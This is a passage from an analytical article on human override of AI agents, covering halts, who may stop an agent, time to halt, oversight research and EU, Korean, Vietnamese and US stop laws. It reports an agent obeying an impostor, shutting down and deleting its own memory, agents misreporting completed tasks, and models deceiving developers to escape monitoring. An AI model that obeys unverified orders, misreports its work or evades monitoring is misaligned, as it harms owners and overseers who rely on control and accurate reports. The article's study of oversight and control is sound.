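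In an orderly halt, the agent program takes on no more invoices but finishes the current one. It waits for the bank's reply, marks the invoice as paid, completes the log and releases its credentials. The ledger then matches the bank's records, and the shop can restart the agent without risk of a second payment. Ordinary program code should handle these steps, because the model may be the part that has gone wrong. The code needs only a few fixed instructions: mark the invoice as paid if the bank confirms the payment, leave it as due if the bank refuses, and flag it for a person if no reply arrives before the deadline.

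If the employee had pressed stop before the instruction went to the bank, an orderly stop would have meant dropping the invoice without paying it. The agent's designer therefore has to decide in advance the point after which a stopped agent should finish a task rather than abandon it. For a payment, that point is when the agent sends the instruction to the bank.

An orderly halt keeps the records consistent but doesn't recover the money. Suppose the employee pressed stop because she realised the invoice was forged. She now needs a compensating action, which here consists of a request to the bank to recover the £3,000 and a reversing entry in the ledger. The original payment stays in both sets of records, with the correction after it. If both steps succeed, the shop gets its money back and an auditor can follow what happened.

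The employee should wait for the money to arrive before she reverses the ledger entry. If she reverses it first and the bank then fails to recover the money, the shop's books will show £3,000 that it doesn't have. The money may never arrive, because recovery depends on the bank that received the payment and on whether the forger has already emptied the account.

She also needs access to the bank's payment system to ask for the money back. The stop has revoked the agent's credential, as it should, so the shop's staff need their own. If the agent's credential was the shop's only way into the system, she will be waiting on a telephone helpline while the forger moves the money on.

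## Who may stop an agent, on what evidence and how fast

A stop button doesn't help if the employee who sees the bad refunds isn't allowed to press it, or spends an hour making sure first. Perez argues that, besides having the technical means to stop a system, an institution has to settle who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Perez is writing for lawmakers, but any organisation that runs an agent has to answer the same questions for its own staff.

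### Authority to stop

The first person to see a danger often has no power to act on it. According to Perez, federal law assigns emergency shutdown in American process plants to "qualified operators", while other employees may only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012, California changed the rules for oil refineries so that any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

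Railways once gave more people the power to stop a train. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others who might come across an obstruction to carry detonators, small charges that clipped to the rail and exploded when a wheel passed over them. A driver who ran over one had to stop, whoever had put it there. Failing to stop could kill passengers, a much greater harm than the delay from a needless stop.

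The kettle shop could use the same reasoning to decide who gets which power. It could let any employee pause the agent, because a needless pause only delays a few refunds. It could let the manager on duty stop the agent and revoke its credentials. After a stop, it could let only the owner restart the agent, because a hasty restart can repeat the damage.

Letting many people stop a system invites misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. British law makes it an offence to use such an alarm without reasonable cause, but the alarms remain within reach. The shop can similarly keep the pause control available, log who uses it and ask why afterwards. If the owner punishes an employee for an honest mistake, the next employee will probably wait too long to pause the agent.

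These powers should belong to roles, and someone has to fill each role whenever the agent is running. A bank can pay for an on-call rota at night, but a shop may do better to withdraw the agent's refund tool when the last employee goes home. The agent can still answer questions and look up orders, while refunds wait until morning.

The manager also needs to know whom to call at the payment gateway and the software company. Perez gives the example of the Conficker worm, which spread across the internet from 2008. The effort to contain it depended on voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers instead of advance agreements. One participant later recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit.

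### An order from the wrong person

The more people who can stop an agent, the more important it is to check who is giving the order. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe in full the agent that obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. They set up OpenClaw agents on isolated cloud machines and gave them email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them, mostly through the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris.

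Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the requests to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because Ash detected that the account's permanent Discord user ID didn't match Chris's.

The impostor next opened a private channel with Ash. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, so it relied on the display name and the tone of the messages and accepted the impostor as its owner. Besides shutting down and handing over administrative access, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of dealings with people.

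Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, but warn that this depends on the platform having such IDs. It would also rely on the model to check the ID. Perez wants three things to run independently of the agent: the check on who is giving an order, the check on whether that person may give it, and the stop itself. In the shop, the manager would sign in to the staff screen with her own account and a code from her phone. Ordinary software would compare her role with the list of people who may stop the agent, and the order would never pass through the model.

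Ash also obeyed the real Chris, but with no better reason than it had for obeying the impostor. A different researcher had pressed Ash over a genuine breach of privacy until it agreed to leave the server. Ash had been promising to go for more than an hour when Chris told it that it could stay, and it complied at once. Shapira and colleagues call this an owner override, but Chris had only sent a message that the model happened to follow, just as it had followed the impostor's messages in the private channel.

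The experiment was designed to find individual failures, and its agents had unusually free access to their own machines. Its results therefore do not show how often an impostor would succeed elsewhere.

The proof required for an order should depend on the damage a false one could do. Authentication takes time, and a manager who has lost her phone should still be able to stop the agent from paying out money. At worst, a false pause stops the shop's refunds for an hour, so an employee's ordinary login is enough. Cancelling every credential could close the business for a day, so it should require the code as well. Nobody should be able to delete the agent's records or change its owner through a chat message.

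### Evidence, and whose warning counts

Process plants set many of their shutdown thresholds in advance, but people can still misjudge an alarm. In November 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators attributed them to a familiar problem with water collecting in the pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

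An alert that reads "refund volume high" can also be explained away, for example by last week's sale. A better rule specifies the response. For example, if the agent has approved more than 90% of claims in the past hour, the employee on duty pauses it first and then looks for the reason.

An employee shouldn't need to know why an agent is going wrong before she stops it. Aviation regulators, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. China acted first, on 11 March, and the United States was the last of the main regulators to follow, on 13 March.

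Stopping too much on weak evidence can also do harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a court objected because the government had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If the shop has evidence against one agent, it should be able to stop that agent and leave the others running.

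An agent can fail without taking any single alarming action. It may approve slightly weaker claims each week until it is paying almost everyone. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor that looked for such drift detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For the refund agent, this means watching totals and trends, such as refunds per customer, as well as individual payments.

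An agent's own account of what it has done is poor evidence. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues document, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. If the agent says it has stopped issuing refunds, the manager should check the gateway's payment records before believing it.

People outside the shop may know about a problem first. A customer who has received six refunds for one kettle knows something is wrong, but if she emails the support address, the refund agent will handle her message. The shop needs a separate contact that reaches a person. The bank's fraud team could use it too, as could the warehouse staff, who may have noticed that no broken kettles are coming back.

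Outsiders can help by raising an alarm, even if they have no power to stop the agent themselves. On current British trains, a passenger alarm used between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or go on to the next platform. But the person who raises the alarm needs to know that it was received. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. Seeing no response, about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

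### The time budget

While people notice a problem, discuss it and give the order, the agent goes on working. If it acts at a steady rate, the number of harmful actions before a halt is:

*rate of action × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)*

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until someone notices it. Decision time runs from then until an authorised person gives the order to stop the agent. Propagation time runs from that order until the agent's last action ends.

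In this invented example, the kettle shop pays about 150 refunds on an ordinary day. A fault starts twenty copies of the agent at once, and together they pay 120 bogus refunds a minute at £40 each. An employee notices after 6 minutes and takes 3 more to reach the manager and get a decision. The stop then takes half a minute to reach every copy. In those 9.5 minutes the shop pays 1,140 bogus refunds and loses £45,600.

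| What the shop changes | Minutes until halt | Bogus refunds | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 1,140 | £45,600 |
| The stop takes effect instantly | 9 | 1,080 | £43,200 |
| The manager decides in half a minute | 7 | 840 | £33,600 |
| The employee notices after 1 minute | 4.5 | 540 | £21,600 |
| The agents must wait for approval after 200 refunds | – | 200 | £8,000 |

A faster stop mechanism would help the shop very little here. The shop would gain far more from noticing the problem sooner, or from letting the employee pause the agents without asking the manager. The 35-second maximum that OpenAI reports for its own halts also covers only the time a halt takes to propagate.

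The limit of 200 refunds works better than any of these because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. The agents reach it in 100 seconds, well before the employee sees a problem. The count has to cover all twenty copies together, since a separate limit for each would allow 4,000 refunds. The limit also has to be higher than the normal volume. If the shop normally paid 2,000 refunds a day, a limit of 200 would require someone's approval ten times a day, and each careless approval would release another £8,000.

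Night cover matters for the same reason. If the fault began at 11 pm and nobody checked until 8 am, the shop would lose almost £2.6 million, or its whole account balance if that was smaller.

The formula is less useful for rare, large actions. A single wrong transfer of £45,600 does the same damage before anyone can detect it, so the shop needs an approval step for large payments.

A drill that begins when the manager presses the button measures only the propagation delay. To measure all three delays, the shop can make a test copy of the agent misbehave, with no real money involved and no warning to the staff on duty.

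### How well people supervise agents

Approval gates and alarms depend on people paying attention, and the research is discouraging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It also describes anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed the robot past a clearly marked safe route, even though it had malfunctioned earlier.

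Attention also fades when people watch a machine that rarely fails (vigilance decrement). Htin attributes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 partly to this effect, because the pilots failed to check their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. The safety driver in a self-driving Uber car was streaming a television show around the time the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Critics call a person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they have little control over.

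Even people who notice a problem may not stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. According to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Many official policies nevertheless rely on human oversight. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 41 documents, including legislation, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools. According to Perez's summary, it concluded that these policies make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a human check that people can't perform. The review predates today's agents and concerns public-sector algorithms, so it is more relevant to approval gates than to stop buttons.

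Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test with an AI agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do programming tasks with the agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

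Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people protecting their own work may check more carefully. But data from ordinary use also suggest that many people don't want to review every step. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Most requests are probably safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

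In a February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets these differences as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

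That is plausible, but most interruptions weren't emergencies. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the typical user was probably still at the keyboard. Overseeing an agent that runs all night is much harder for the employee responsible.

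People may also misjudge their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me (2026)*, a preliminary study of twelve people, found that participants could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise them at the time. There is still little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* notes that most research either tests people on artificial checking tasks or covers only concepts and frameworks. Much of the research on agents covers programmers, who are better placed than most employees to understand what an agent is doing.

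These findings are a reason to ask people fewer and more substantial questions. The shop might let software screen ordinary refunds and send an employee only the unusual ones, or have her review the agent's plan for a whole batch. She could record her own decision before seeing the agent's, so that she anchors on it less. Htin proposes a similar step for judges who use risk scores, and argues that operators need training in how the system fails as well as how it works. The shop could also borrow the design of Anthropic's experiment by putting an obviously bad refund in the approval queue each week and recording whether anyone refuses it.

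An employee also has to find a problem before she can respond to it, so *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)* focuses on helping people locate errors in an agent's work. For the refund agent, showing the employee a customer's previous refunds beside each request would probably help more than a warning to be careful.

### Working without the agent and restarting it

A manager will be reluctant to stop an agent if the business can't run without it. Perez proposes a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. The kettle shop can work out its own minimum. At 30 refunds an hour, an employee would need five hours to process an ordinary day's 150. Doing refunds manually for one afternoon each month would keep her in practice and reveal an expired password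 before she has to take over from the agent.

Someone also has to make sure that a stopped system stays stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Similarly, a colleague who reboots the shop's server for an unrelated reason could restart the refund agent, so the stop needs to remain in force until the owner lifts it.

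The 737 MAX grounding offers a model for deciding when to restart. The US regulator required specific corrections to every aircraft before allowing it to fly again. It set no date for the aircraft's return and didn't wait for the accident investigations to finish. The refund agent's owner might similarly require someone to fix the fault and then run the requests that caused the trouble through a test copy. If the copy handles them correctly, the shop could restart with a single agent and a limit of 20 refunds, then raise the limit after a few days.

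### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often stops happen, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version, Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 independently. In 187 of these, AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Fixed rules resolved many of the disagreements between the models, and Perez decided the hardest cases himself.

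Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. For example, Perez recorded no stop when a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, even though the mall took its robots out of use within days.

Technical means built into the system stopped it in only 32 of the 241 cases. Private organisations withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases, agencies or governments ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34.

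Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found that 340 had one available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, technology was the more common gap, missing in 30 of 35 cases.

That reversal seems to suggest that companies with agents need better controls more than new rules, but only six of the 30 technical cases involved software agents, which is too few to support a conclusion about agents that pay refunds or invoices. Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and 15 of the cases involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The comparison was also exploratory and not among the hypotheses he had registered in advance.

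The overall result in favour of legal gaps depends partly on a coding rule. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thought the missing element was a reliable way to detect deepfakes would classify many of these cases as technical.

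The two models agreed on 91% of incidents when deciding whether AI was central to the harm, 80% when identifying what had stopped it, and 60% when judging whether a stop was feasible. They had particular trouble with operators that could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so, because these cases could be coded either as an available stop that nobody used or as a missing legal power. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder cases, and changed the coding of five.

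The database also leaves out most successful stops. If an employee halts a shop's agent after ten bad refunds, the shop corrects its accounts and newspapers are unlikely to report it. The 80% figure therefore describes harms that became public, and overrides could fail much less often in ordinary use.

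## What general AI and data protection laws require

Among general laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an override. It calls for a way to stop high-risk systems, but that requirement won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it doesn't cover many everyday business agents.

### The stop in the AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the deployer's staff who oversee it intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". That procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Perez explains that the provider must also assess the necessary oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. A bank that buys an agent to assess loan applications should therefore find instructions for stopping it in the manual.

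According to recital 73 of the EU AI Act, oversight measures should include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Although recitals only guide interpretation, a stop mechanism that depends on the model's cooperation, such as a chat window where staff can ask it to stop, would probably not be enough.

Article 14(4) requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some room to argue about which ones a system needs. If a system ranks loan applications and a person decides each one, its provider might argue that a stop function would add little. That argument is much weaker for an agent that sends the rejections itself.

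Article 14 sets no time limit for a halt, doesn't require anyone to undo what the agent has done, and gives public authorities no power to use the stop. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk, it can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period of up to 15 working days. Recall includes disabling a system's use, so the authority can eventually have a running agent disabled. But in three weeks, an agent that handled 360 requests an hour, like the refund agent, could handle more than 180,000.

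### The deployer's duty to suspend use

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must suspend use if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

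Article 26(5) doesn't mention an override, but it implies a modest duty to have some way of suspending the agent, because a deployer without one can't comply. Withdrawing the agent's credentials might satisfy this duty, and an agent that only loses its owner's money doesn't trigger it. Perez also objects that deployers judge for themselves whether a risk exists. The provider writes the instructions, and the deployer has no independent way to find dangers the provider missed.

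Under a special provision, financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Sector rules therefore determine what monitoring they must do. The provision does not extend to the duty to suspend.

A company can also become a provider without intending to, and so take on duties that another company is better able to carry out. Article 25 gives a company the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. Suppose the kettle shop opens a branch in Dublin and sets a general office agent to screen job applicants. The shop would then probably have to provide a way to stop the agent, even though a software company still runs it. The software company would have to cooperate and give reasonable technical access, unless it had specified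 that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Perez notes that the Act ties this help to conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, and doesn't mention help with stopping the system.

### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

The Act classifies systems largely by their purpose. Nannini and colleagues map common kinds of business agent to its categories. Agents that screen CVs, rank job candidates or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. For agents that write code, draft sales emails or summarise research, the Act mostly imposes only transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. The Dublin branch's refund agent would belong in this group. If it also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it would probably become high-risk.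 The Act has a separate route for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, so a stop button alone would not make such an agent lawful.

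The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, any duty on a European bank to be able to stop its loan agent has to come from other law.

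### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, may already require human override in some cases. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

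If an AI agent at an Irish bank rejects a loan application, the applicant can ask for human intervention, and the bank has to provide somebody who can change the result. This can correct one decision, but it doesn't stop the agent.

Perez thinks this is the right design for its purpose, because a person contesting a loan or a grade wants someone to look at the decision again, not to halt the model. A halt makes sense when a model is making systematic errors. Newer laws also focus on individual decisions. Under the AI Act, people will be able to ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them, and Colorado will add a right to human review from January 2027, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

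Article 22 may still influence how a bank sets up its agent. It covers only decisions that software makes alone, so the bank can stay outside it by having an employee make the real decision at an approval gate. This doesn't work if the employee approves whatever the agent proposes, because the agent is then still deciding in practice. The article is less likely to protect the kettle shop's customers, because refusing a £40 refund is unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough for it to apply.

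The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU separated that package from the AI changes and had not adopted it when the article was published. Freshfields expects agreement on the data and cybersecurity proposals in the first half of 2027.

### Seven binding stops in forty instruments

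Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and policies on AI, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, to see which provide for stopping a system. He counted a provision as binding if it lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires the capacity to halt. Only seven of the forty contain a binding provision, and only three of those apply to systems in operation.

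| Law | Who acts, and when | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider builds in a stop; the deployer suspends use if it sees a risk | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A government agency requests a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer, provider or state suspends the system after a serious incident | The running system |
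| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister orders a company to end a breach of its safety duties | The company's provision of the system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider stops illegal content; the regulator suspends the service in serious cases | Content or the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider limits or stops the service on finding a major security threat; the regulator can also order a stop | The service |
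| California AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has disabled the labelling of AI content | The licensee's use |

The count of seven out of forty understates how common binding stop provisions are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards or corporate commitments, most of which have no legal force on any subject. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen contain a binding stop provision.

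The survey covers enacted laws whether or not they apply yet. Because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, only the Korean and Vietnamese provisions currently apply to systems in use.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" where this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies adopt shutdown measures, so an agency could request a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government without a dedicated body. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact systems but mentions emergency shutdown only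 in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension when necessary. Deployers must record and report the incident and help put it right, but the law doesn't require them to suspend the system. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and gives systems already in use another twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state can still order a suspension if it finds a risk of serious harm.

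### Proposals for a kill switch

According to Perez, no American AI law gives anyone the power to stop a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law lets the recipient of the report intervene.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would change this for the largest developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

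After a defined incident, the department could order a company to use them. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming operation.

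Few deployers would have duties under the bill. It covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and only companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A bank that uses such a system only for its own work would not be covered. The bill might not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which preceded it by days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, while that breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

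At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. In September, Rand Paul blocked a similar Senate bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026 he issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues listed the order among recent proposals to require a kill switch. An executive order directs the state's own agencies, so a binding duty on private companies would normally need legislation.

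The UK government, by contrast, has rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline refers to superintelligences built in the United States, which suggests the objection that a British switch might do little about foreign systems. That objection has little force for a British bank that wants to halt its own refund agent, because the bank can cancel the agent's credentials wherever the model was built. Britain also has no general AI statute, so any duty on the bank to be able to halt its agent would have to come from financial regulation or other existing law.

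Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and to decide which steps need a person's approval. A company does not break the law by ignoring the framework, but a customer or a court might ask why it did.

### The laws outside the survey

Perez deliberately left out laws that regulate existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes and employment discrimination law. That is sensible for a study of AI law, but it excludes the rules a sector-based duty would depend on. The figure of seven in forty therefore does not show how many banking, medical or transport rules require an override.

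The exclusion can leave out a lot, as two Texas laws that Perez cites as examples show. One requires the state's transport department to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that isn't in safe operational condition. The other bars firms that review medical treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly, so an agent doing that work would have no lawful adverse decision for anyone to override.

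Laws written in technology-neutral terms continue to apply to people who act through AI agents, according to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that drew on more than twenty members of Singapore's legal community. Its examples include data protection and consumer protection laws. Most of the group also thought that contract law and the law of negligence, which requires reasonable care towards others, could deal with many cases of harm.

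A court hearing a negligence claim might well ask whether a company that ran an agent nobody could stop had taken reasonable care. But a claimant can sue only after the agent has caused a loss, and then has to prove who was at fault. The group expected claimants to find this hard, because agents are technically complex and several companies may share responsibility for one. A regulator enforcing a sector rule can act before anyone has lost money, by asking a bank to demonstrate that it can stop its agent.

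## The argument for a duty, and when guidance binds

A supervisor who tells a bank to build a way to stop its AI agent needs a legal basis for the demand. If no AI law provides one, the supervisor has to look for a basis in banking rules and guidance, few of which mention agents.

### Five premises

The argument that such texts already require an override has five premises, and a text creates the duty only if all five hold for it.

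1. Coverage: the text applies to the activity, whatever tool performs it.
2. Content: it requires control, supervision or the ability to intervene.
3. Necessity: an organisation that uses an agent can't achieve this without a human override.
4. Force: the text binds, or ignoring it has legal consequences.
5. Addressee: the organisation that it binds is able to supply the override.

Suppose a rule requires banks to keep effective control of their payments, and one bank uses an agent to refund disputed card charges. Refunds are payments, so the rule covers them and requires the bank to control them. If the bank can't control the agent without a way to halt it, and can install one, it must do so. Force might fail if the same wording appeared only in guidance. Content would fail if the rule required an annual review instead of control.

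Cihon, in *Chilling autonomy*, also starts from existing law, arguing that laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime already give policymakers tools to steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. This claim is more modest because a government can have tools to encourage overrides even if no deployer has a duty to provide them.

Coverage has the most support, because an organisation usually can't escape a rule by saying that software did the act. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer by treating the chatbot as a separate entity. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the case was a straightforward consumer dispute and doesn't bind American courts, but still thinks an agent's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defence to liability. TechRadar's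 *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* takes the same view of hacking laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

Others find the law less clear. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that most legal frameworks, including the rules on authority, negligence and consent, assume that a person made a decision. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of consumer protection statutes that rely on a human buyer reading a disclosure before paying. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes a middle position, arguing that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, needs refinement but not replacement. Many scholars think the usual tests of causation fail when AI is unpredictable, but Herbosch replies that courts already handle similar uncertainty in medical malpractice,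 where it may be unclear whether a treatment affected the patient's recovery.

These doubts matter most for rules about what a person must know or decide. A rule that a loan officer must personally consider each application is hard to apply to an agent, but a rule that a bank must control its payments is much easier to apply because it concerns the bank's operations, not anyone's state of mind.

What a text requires depends on its exact verb. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that policy documents often confuse oversight with control. They define control as operational and exercised beforehand or in real time. An override is control in this sense, so a text that requires control is better evidence for a duty than one that requires oversight, which a committee might provide by reading a quarterly report. Artzt and deVadoss want a stricter test, under which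 oversight counts only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. But they are proposing what the law should require, and a bank could reasonably say that its own rulebook doesn't go that far.

On Necessity, Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. However, a person with a stop button may also be too slow.

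Who bears the duty is unclear mainly when an organisation rents its agents from a provider. Interface points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. If lawmakers treated agents the same way, more of the duty would fall on providers. Even so, a bank that can't switch off its supplier's software can usually cancel the credentials it gave the agent, or refuse to buy a product that has no stop function, so it would have trouble persuading a supervisor that it had no means of override.

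Force is harder to establish, and the answer depends on the country.

### The United States

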